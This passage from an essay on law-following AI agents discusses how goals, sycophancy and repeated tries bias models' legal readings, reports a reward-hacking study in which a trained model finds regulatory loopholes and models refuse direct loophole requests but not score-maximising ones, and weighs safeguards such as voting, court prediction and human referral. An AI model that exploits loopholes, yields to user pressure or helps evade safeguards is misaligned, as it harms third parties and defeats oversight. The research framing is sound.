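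The order of the arguments has no legal relevance, so its effect is easier to assess. Reversing it changed the winner in 11 to 18 percent of trials for the large commercial models and in 58 percent for the worst small model.

In those trials, both parties presented arguments, but a user arguing with his own agent has no opponent. Suttle and Lillis also tested something close to this. They had each model decide a case without arguments, then showed it an argument for the losing side. When the model saw the argument but no record of its earlier decision, the share of decisions that changed ranged from 7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 93 percent for Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model.

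When the model's earlier decision stayed in the conversation, as a refusal normally would, GPT-5.1 was harder to persuade but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much easier. Claude switched in 11 percent of cases when it saw the argument alone, and in 55 percent when the argument came as a reply to its own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute the increase to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. This is a problem for a law-following agent, because the user who objects to a refusal is the person it is supposed to resist. Newer models may behave differently, and the gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude suggests that developers have some control over this tendency.

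Competent judges had reached opposite decisions on every case in the study, so an agent that lets its user talk it from one defensible answer to the other has not clearly broken the law. Suttle and Lillis deliberately left out easy questions because they expected competent models to get those right whatever anyone argued. That is plausible for the best models, but the landlord's fraud is an easy question, so the study doesn't show whether a user could argue an agent into the wrong answer about it.

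A user can also get what he wants from an agent by lying about the facts, and no improvement in legal interpretation would prevent this. If the landlord says that a forged lease is genuine, his agent may apply the law correctly to what he told it and still help him commit a crime.

Nobody appears to have shown selection for permissive readings in a working agent that applies real law. The tax and card experiments show it on toy rules, the persuasion study shows it in models that judge other people's disputes, and the effect of retries follows mostly from arithmetic. Researchers could test for it directly without much difficulty by giving an agent the same statute and facts twice, once when the permissive reading would let it finish its job and once when it had nothing to gain from that reading, and comparing the answers.

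### Loopholes

Exploiting a loophole is different, because the agent's reading can be stable and formally correct. Suppose the city replaces "regular" with a rule that counts family money only if it arrives in at least nine months of the year. The tenant's sister then sends the same total in eight larger payments. Every competent reader agrees that the money doesn't count, but the new schedule still defeats the council's aim of measuring what a household can afford.

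Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied how readily a model finds such gaps. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities had later closed with amendments. They removed those amendments and used reinforcement learning to train an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to score as well as it could under the old rules, for instance by saving a traveller money. They never told it to look for loopholes. Each time a strategy succeeded, the program added a rule against it, so the model had to find another.

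On average across the 32 systems, the model's strategies matched 61.25 percent of the amendments that regulators had made. About 91 percent of the strategies matched at least one amendment. Another AI model judged the matches, but it agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 sample pairs, so its count is probably about right.

When the researchers sampled the untrained model the same number of times, it already reached 53.75 percent. Most of the success therefore came from repeated tries rather than training. The result is better evidence that more attempts raise the chance of success than that optimisation turns models into legal hackers.

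Memory may also have helped the model, since news reports and forums had discussed the historical loopholes and it could have read about them. In a simulation of US drug patent rules, the fixes needed to block its strategies came in the same order as real reforms of 2003 and 2013, followed by others that Congress has debated but not passed. Liu and colleagues present this as the model retracing the history of regulation, but a model that remembered the policy debate might produce the same sequence. However, the model also found about 52 percent of the loopholes planted in invented rule systems, where it had nothing to remember, although people had checked that those loopholes could be found.

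The program rejected any strategy that broke one of the newly added rules, but no court or lawyer judged whether the strategies were lawful, which would have been a much stricter test. One plan for cheap air travel matched nine of ten later amendments, but part of it served to hide the traveller's actions from the airline. That is closer to evasion than to a loophole, and a law-following agent should at least have hesitated.

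Perhaps the most worrying results concern safeguards. Models often refused when the researchers asked outright for loopholes, but almost never when asked to maximise a score, though both requests produced the same kind of strategy. The trained model recognised only 37 percent of its own strategies as exploitative when asked to review them. Much harsher penalties delayed the first loophole but hardly reduced the total. Four other open models gave similar results, matching 46 to 52 percent of amendments. Liu and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, which may be better at recognising loopholes and are presumably also better at finding them.

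Whether a law-following agent may use a loophole depends on what law-following means. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast their proposal with the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what will happen to him if he breaks it, and who therefore sees a loophole as an opportunity. They think developers can build agents that act as though the law were binding in itself. Kolt considers this an open question. He quotes a prediction that an AI system with all the world's laws and financial data, told to seek "maximum profit legally", would find new tricks, some of them beyond human comprehension. He thinks a system that responds only to sanctions would surely do this. Kolt and colleagues also leave open how to make AI systems obey the spirit of the law as well as the letter.

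Legislators can defend against permissive readings by drafting more detailed rules, or by passing broad standards that let a court look past the form of a transaction. Many countries, for example, have a general anti-avoidance rule, under which courts can cancel the tax savings from a scheme that fits the words of the tax code but defeats its aim. Detailed rules leave less room for interpretation, but a clever agent can arrange its actions to fall just outside them. Broad standards catch such schemes but leave the agent more to interpret, so an anti-avoidance rule stops a law-following agent only if the agent reads it honestly.

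The speed of finding loopholes also matters. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, partly according to how fast the chips could exchange data. Nvidia designed versions that stayed under the limit, and the government took about a year to close the gap. If AI agents can find the next gap in an afternoon, a year is too slow. Large parts of the law have also worked tolerably because paying a lawyer to get around them cost more than obeying them, and cheap legal advice removes that protection.

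Legislators have an advantage too, because they choose the rules and can run the same models on a draft before they enact it. Liu and colleagues recommend this, with experts checking the results. It seems realistic for a few high-stakes statutes, but it is much harder to imagine for a city's entire housing code, and harder still for every city's.

### Acts that no reading permits

"Nearly any action" is an exaggeration if it means that the law itself can be read to allow nearly anything. No competent lawyer would defend forging a lease to collect a subsidy, and Solum's point about easy cases applies to most crimes that people worry about. The tax experiment supports this for models. When the wording was unambiguous, the commercial models applied it correctly 98.6 to 99.9 percent of the time, so the incentive to save their client money with a wrong answer had little effect.

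Selection works on the readings a model actually produces, though, and some of those are ones that no competent lawyer would offer. The number of independent tries needed for an even chance of a permission is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{0.69}{p}$$

If an agent wrongly permits a plainly illegal act once in a million runs, someone would need about 690,000 tries for an even chance of getting permission. If it does so once in a hundred runs, they would need only 69. Ordinary testing has trouble distinguishing these agents. GPT-5's 200 correct decisions on the car accident are compatible with an error rate of 1.5 percent, at which 46 tries would give an even chance. The leniency that Liao and colleagues found when models read many rules together could raise the rate further. However, 46 versions of the same request are fairly easy to notice if someone is tracking them.

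A plainly illegal project can also be hard to recognise when it is split into steps. Liu and colleagues note that a plan may become harmful only when an agent combines several steps that are each permissible alone. Courts have long dealt with this in tax cases by treating linked steps as one transaction. An agent could do the same, but only if it can see the whole plan. It can't do so if the user gives each step to a different agent.

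The argument is strongest where the law leaves the most to judgment. O'Keefe and colleagues point out in their workshop report that reasonableness standards appear throughout the law, so an agent will constantly have to decide what a reasonable person would do. The problem is more alarming in the law of war, where an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. They quote the view that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. Civilians also lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and states often treat the scope of that phrase as largely undefinable. An agent choosing targets under orders to win could find a permissive reading of either test without saying anything a lawyer would call absurd. O'Keefe and colleagues also note that allied soldiers may die if an overly cautious weapon refuses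 a lawful target.

Many crimes also depend on a person's state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. The agent would then be judging its own purpose or its user's, and a generous description of that purpose ("the client wants to present his finances favourably") can make an act seem lawful, just as a generous reading of the law can.

The proposal itself creates another opening. Its supporters don't want agents to obey every law to the letter, because people resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as speed limits. So an agent has to decide which laws it may follow loosely, and its goal can bias that decision just as it can bias its reading of a clause.

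## Ways to make an agent's reading predictable

An agent's goal has less influence on its reading of the law if somebody else has already narrowed the possible readings. The city could narrow them for its housing agent by fixing an interpretive method and redrafting the regulation, by letting the agent act only when several readings agree, or by tying the agent's reading to what a court would decide. Alternatively, the city could accept that the agent's readings vary and let an institution make the final decision where the variation matters.

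### Fixed methods and clearer rules

He et al. tested both fixed methods of interpretation and redrafted rules on their 56 chatbot principles. Five open models judged whether an AI system's replies in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. The models answered yes or no without explanation, and each always picked its most likely answer, so chance played little part. On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half of the conversations.

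Some of that disagreement probably arose because the models couldn't answer that a rule was irrelevant, and has little to do with what the rules mean. For example, one of the most divisive rules requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", but a recipe for onion soup neither indicates that desire nor harms humanity.

The researchers then had the models judge 5,000 conversations against the five rules that had divided the panel most. The models did this both without instructions on how to interpret the rules and under each of twelve interpretive strategies. Two of the strategies were textualism and purposivism, and the other ten came from narrower maxims, for example that a drafter who leaves something off a list meant to exclude it. The table gives the panel's average entropy in bits, where 0 means that all five models agreed.

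| What the reply must do | No method | Textualist | Purposivist | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| Assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
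| Average | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

Textualism and purposivism reduced disagreement by about the same modest amount, although they often lead to opposite verdicts. Choosing one of them for the housing agent therefore makes its readings slightly more stable, but may change the result for many tenants. The last column gives an optimistic estimate, because it uses the strategy that turned out best for each rule. No strategy did best on all five rules, so a housing code with a hundred sections might need a separate choice for each one.

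Redrafting the rules had a much larger effect, though on a narrower test. This time the panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each conversation under all twelve strategies. The researchers again chose the five most divisive rules, which were different ones for this panel. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and reinforcement learning rewarded it according to

$$r = 0.8\,(1-D) + 0.2\,S$$

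Here *D* is the average entropy on a set of difficult conversations, and *S* measures how closely the new text resembles the old, character by character. A rule to "minimize overall threats to humanity" became one to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". The rule's entropy on 5,000 new conversations fell from 0.413 to 0.033, and the best revisions of the other four rules also had entropies below 0.1.

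The new wording hardly looks more precise than the old. Perhaps this model just gives the same verdict on it under every strategy, in which case other models' verdicts might still differ. Entropy measures only whether verdicts match, so a rule that every reply satisfied would have zero entropy.

A small edit can turn a duty to speak out into a duty to refrain, as the revised rule on torture shows. The original required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The best revision says that replies must not "promote or condone" these things, and its entropy is about a tenth of the original's. A neutral account of medieval punishments arguably breaks the original rule but plainly satisfies the new one. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions thought the meaning had largely survived, and their average score was 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a statute, the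 difference could matter a great deal. If a landlord's duty to oppose harassment became a duty not to promote it, the landlord would probably no longer have to act when one tenant harasses another.

A simpler method, which prompted the smaller model for revisions and kept whichever caused the least disagreement, did worse. It turned a rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand for "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme", since it is easy to agree on whether a reply contains a rhyme.

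The city council could use the same technique more safely to find the clauses its agent reads inconsistently, and then redraft them itself. But He et al. point out that vague wording helps laws to pass, because each side can hope its own meaning will prevail, and that it leaves room for circumstances nobody foresaw. A council divided over help from relatives may have agreed on the word "regular" because it left the dispute open.

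### Acting only when several readings agree

If the regulation stays as it is, the agent can read it several times before acting. Suppose it takes five independent readings and goes ahead only if all five permit the act. If each reading permits a lawful act 90 percent of the time and an unlawful one 10 percent of the time, the chances of going ahead are

$$0.9^5 \approx 0.59 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1^5 = 0.00001$$

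The agent would carry out an unlawful act only once in 100,000 attempts, but it would refuse 41 percent of lawful ones. A less strict rule has a different balance of errors:

| Readings that must permit the act | Lawful act goes ahead | Unlawful act goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 91.9% | 0.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 59.0% | 0.001% |

A simple majority of the five readings leads to fewer wrongful permissions and fewer wrongful refusals than a single reading. Whether to require more than a majority depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Requiring all five readings to permit an act, instead of four, changes the outcome only when exactly four permit it, which is 729 times as likely for a lawful act as for an unlawful one. So if lawful and unlawful requests are equally common, unanimity is better than four out of five only if a wrongful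 permission does more than 729 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. For requiring four readings instead of three, the threshold is 9 times as much harm. Most real requests are lawful, which raises both thresholds, to about 14,000 and 171 if 19 in 20 requests are lawful.

Refusals also add up over a long job. If a job has ten lawful steps and each needs unanimous permission, the agent will finish it only about once in 200 attempts. Refusing is also not always the cautious choice. If the agency has a legal duty to send the tenant a notice by a certain date, an agent that declines to send it breaks the law.

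The arithmetic depends on the readings being independent. Suppose that in half of all cases the five readings stand or fall together, because they share whatever causes the mistake. An unlawful act then goes ahead with probability

$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.05$$

That is 5,000 times the earlier figure, and adding more readings of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Five runs of one model share all of its stable misreadings. Models from different makers may share fewer, though the results on split appeals suggest they share some. Five agents that lean towards broad readings, as the models in He and colleagues' panel did, might all count the sister's money because the regulation uses the words "any source". Their agreement would then be weak evidence that the regulation requires counting it.

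The city could get more varied readings by giving each copy of the agent a different interpretive method. In an exploratory test on one model, He and colleagues found that three or four of their twelve strategies accounted for most of the disagreement. If the agent acted only when a textualist copy, a purposivist copy and one or two others all agreed, it would catch many of the cases where the outcome depends on the method. It would still miss errors that occur under every method, such as a misread bank statement.

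A majority vote across repeated runs can at least make the result repeatable for the sister's money, where neither answer is clearly unlawful. An agent that counts the money in 60 percent of single runs would count it in 68 percent of reviews if each review took the majority answer from five runs, and in about 98 percent with 101 runs. The agency should then record the split, because the agent's steady answers would otherwise hide how close the question was.

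### Predicting what a court would do

Having an agent predict a court's decision ties its reading to an outside authority, whereas majority voting makes the agent agree with itself. Agents from different makers would all aim at the same answer, and designers would not have to choose between textualism and purposivism, because the agent would copy the relevant court's approach. Testers could also score the agent's predictions against later rulings. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues describe this kind of prediction as a crucial task for law-following AI.

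In *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to Oliver Wendell Holmes, who in 1897 defined law as a prediction of what courts will do. They also tested how accurate such predictions are, using 102,721 civil cases from state and federal courts in 12 US states. Their program learned from the earlier cases and forecast the later ones. At each new filing, it estimated the chances that the plaintiff would win, lose or settle, using only what was on record by then.

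The outcome the program rated most likely was correct 61 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for always guessing that the plaintiff would lose. When the program gave a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time. If an agent's confidence was as well founded as this program's, the agent could act alone on its confident predictions and refer the rest.

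The 61 percent figure probably understates how well an agent could predict a ruling on a point of law. The outcome of a lawsuit also depends on disputed evidence and the parties' willingness to settle, and cases with an obvious answer often never reach court. However, more information about the facts, the judge and the lawyers hardly improved the forecasts in unpredictable cases. The outcomes of similar earlier cases were the strongest clue, and a new question has few similar cases to draw on. An agent would then have to rely on its own judgment, which would bring back the instability that prediction was supposed to remove.

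An accurate forecast can also rely on the wrong factors. The program took account of each judge's record and each law firm's win rate. Lera and colleagues note that companies bring many of the routine claims in state courts against people without lawyers, and that some outcomes may be predictable because of who the parties are. A housing agent trained on such cases might learn that tenants without lawyers tend to lose. That would improve its predictions, but a tenant's lack of a lawyer would be a poor reason to count the sister's money.

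Predicting a decision can also differ from applying the law as experts understand it. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, jurors deciding whether someone was negligent care much more about how common a precaution is than about its costs and benefits, although most scholars think costs and benefits should count for more. Language models share the jurors' tendency. An agent should keep it if the goal is to predict juries, but lose it if the goal is to follow the scholars.

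When courts rarely review an official's orders, an agent should ask how a court would rule on an order if the question came before it and both sides argued it properly. If the agent asks instead, as Holmes's "bad man" would, what a court will actually do about an illegal order, the answer may be nothing, because the official has immunity, the victim can't afford to sue, or the president may grant a pardon. Asking how a court would rule also fits Kolt's view that an agent should desirably obey the law even when it faces no sanction. But if courts have hardly ever ruled on such orders, the agent has few decisions to learn from and no later ruling to check its prediction against. This problem affects government agents, for which the case for law-following is strongest.

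Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI system could correctly predict how a good judge would decide and still lack the reasons that a valid judgment needs, because it predicts from correlations in legal texts. The objection concerns AI judges. A law-following agent mostly decides whether to carry out an order, so it may need reasons less, except when its decision goes against someone like the tenant. O'Keefe and colleagues describe one way to supply reasons, which is to draw a legal argument as a graph in which each step leads to the next and a reader can check every link. Researchers have done this for subjects such as trade secrets and the ownership of wild animals, and are still working on combining the graphs with language models.

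### Guidance, precedents and referral

The city can also settle a question itself by issuing guidance that every agent and caseworker must follow. It could say, for example, that seven or more payments in a year count as regular. Every tenant would then get the same reading on that question, and a tenant who thinks the guidance misreads the regulation would know what to challenge. But someone has to notice the question first, and no agency can write guidance for every combination of facts.

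Precedents fill some of the gaps in rules. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2025) argues that AI models already act like judges because they interpret language and choose between possible actions, and that training data guides a model much as precedent guides a judge. A rule's meaning becomes clearer as judges apply it to varied cases. When past decisions support several answers equally well, a judge chooses based on considerations such as justice or policy and gives reasons that later judges can use. Caputo recommends that AI designers learn from how law combines rules with cases.

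Kolt and colleagues describe early work in which researchers build collections of past decisions to guide AI systems. A housing agent could search such a collection before each decision and either follow the closest case or explain to a supervisor why it doesn't apply. A tenant could cite the same cases at her hearing.

The agent's own decisions would be a bad starting point for the collection of precedents. If the agent counts the sister's money in 60 percent of runs, and the city treats the agent's first answer as binding, there is a 40 percent chance that the less common reading will govern every later case. The precedents should come from hearing officers or courts, after someone has argued the other side.

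To follow precedent, an interpreter also has to find a principle that makes the best sense of past decisions and apply it to the new case, as *Metarules, Judgment and the Algorithmic Future of Financial Regulation in the UK* explains. Suppose a hearing officer once ignored six payments from an uncle. The officer might have done so because six payments are too few, or because the uncle had lost his job and would not be sending more. The tenant's case differs from that one under the first principle but perhaps not under the second. An agent that switches between principles will give unstable readings even if it always finds the right precedent, so the officer should state the principle as well as the result.

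When neither guidance nor precedent settles a question, the agent can refer it to a person. It could reasonably do this when its readings disagree or a prediction falls below 90 percent. If one in twenty of the city's 20,000 files went to a hearing officer for half an hour each, the work would take 500 hours a year, or between a quarter and a third of one full-time job. The hours should fall as the officer's rulings become precedents. Spreading the files among forty caseworkers would take about the same time but bring back the inconsistency between caseworkers.

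Referral misses cases where the agent misreads a rule the same way every time, because the agent's runs don't disagree. The officer should therefore also check a random sample of the files that the agent considered easy. If the agent counted a father's loan repayments as income in every run, the officer would find the error, provided the sample included a few such files.

### Who may choose the reading

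Kolt and colleagues list the interpretive method among the decisions required to design a law-following system. They ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should decide which country's law applies, and the same question arises for the choice of method.

The agent's principal is the worst candidate to choose the method of interpretation. The housing director, who wants every deposit counted, could pick whichever method counts the most, and each rent notice would still follow a respectable theory of interpretation. A developer has less interest in any one rent, but its choice would apply to every customer, so one company could decide how thousands of public bodies read their own rules. That undermines the claim that law is a more legitimate guide than the developer's values. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that such choices can also shift benefits between groups, such as consumers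 and corporations. Training a model to read rules consistently doesn't avoid the problem, since somebody has to choose which reading it learns.

Legislatures have the best claim to set general instructions for reading statutes, and many have already passed interpretation acts that set out how courts should read common expressions. Courts could then decide what those instructions mean, and an agency could fill in details through published guidance that tenants can challenge. The developer would have to show that its agent follows the instructions. Methods would still vary from place to place, because courts read statutes differently, but a tenant could at least find out which method applied to her.

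### Keeping the law open to change

Extremely stable interpretation might freeze the law. One reply, from the online discussion of *Law-Following AI 1*, an introductory essay on the proposal, is that people who dislike a law can change it, and the agent's limits will change too. This is a good answer where a legislature acts. If a council amends a regulation, a law-following agent has to follow the amendment, and doing so doesn't make the agent unstable.

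Law can change without a new statute when courts reconsider what an old one means. This usually starts when somebody acts on an unpopular reading or argues for it. If every agent follows the ruling it expects from a court and refuses to help with anything else, fewer of these disputes will reach court, and agents will have fewer decisions from which to learn that the law has changed. A mistaken ruling could last for decades because no agent would help anyone challenge it.

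Caputo asks how much the past should bind the present, and legal practice suggests a partial answer. American courts treat precedent as strong but not absolute, so they can overrule earlier decisions. Agents can leave that power to the courts and still help people ask courts to use it. The housing agent can apply the current reading when it sets rents, while the tenant's own agent helps her argue that the reading is wrong. Her agent doesn't break the law if that argument loses. The city should also date its guidance and announce changes in advance, so that new readings don't take people by surprise.

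Agents that interpret laws consistently could also enforce them more strictly than anyone intended. O'Keefe and colleagues mention research on what would happen if automated monitoring of the whole internet replaced selective enforcement of the GDPR. Rules that regulators rarely enforce would start to affect people, even where legislators never meant them to apply so aggressively. An agent that interprets such a rule inconsistently softens it by accident, but only for random people. If a rule is too harsh to apply every time, the legislature should soften it for everyone.

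### More stability where more is at stake

How much protection a decision needs depends on the harm a mistake could do. If the housing agent miscounts a gift, the tenant overpays by $29 a month until somebody corrects it, and the agency can refund her. Agreement among three of five readings and a cheap appeal may be enough, especially if the agency keeps the records she would need for the appeal. If the agent can start an eviction, a mistake could leave her homeless before any hearing. The agency could then reasonably require four or all five readings to agree and a person to approve the result, since wrongly refusing to start an eviction would usually only cause a delay.

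Higher stakes should also require more evidence. Suppose the city will accept an average loss of at most $1 per decision from wrong readings. If a typical mistake costs $100, the city can tolerate a 1 percent failure rate, and about 300 trials without a failure would support that rate. If a mistake costs $10,000, the failure rate can be no higher than one in 10,000, which would take about 30,000 such trials to support. Some harms can't sensibly be given a price, and for those a low average loss is not enough.

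Kolt and colleagues list formal guarantees as an alternative to probabilistic ones. A formal proof can show that a program, given correct facts, counts family money only when it arrives in at least nine months of the year, but it can't show that the program reads "regular" correctly, because the word doesn't specify a test to check the program against. If a decision is too dangerous for even a small failure rate, the legislature may have to replace a standard with a rule before it lets an agent decide alone. Nobody has found such a rule for whether an attack would cause excessive harm to civilians, so a person should still make that decision.
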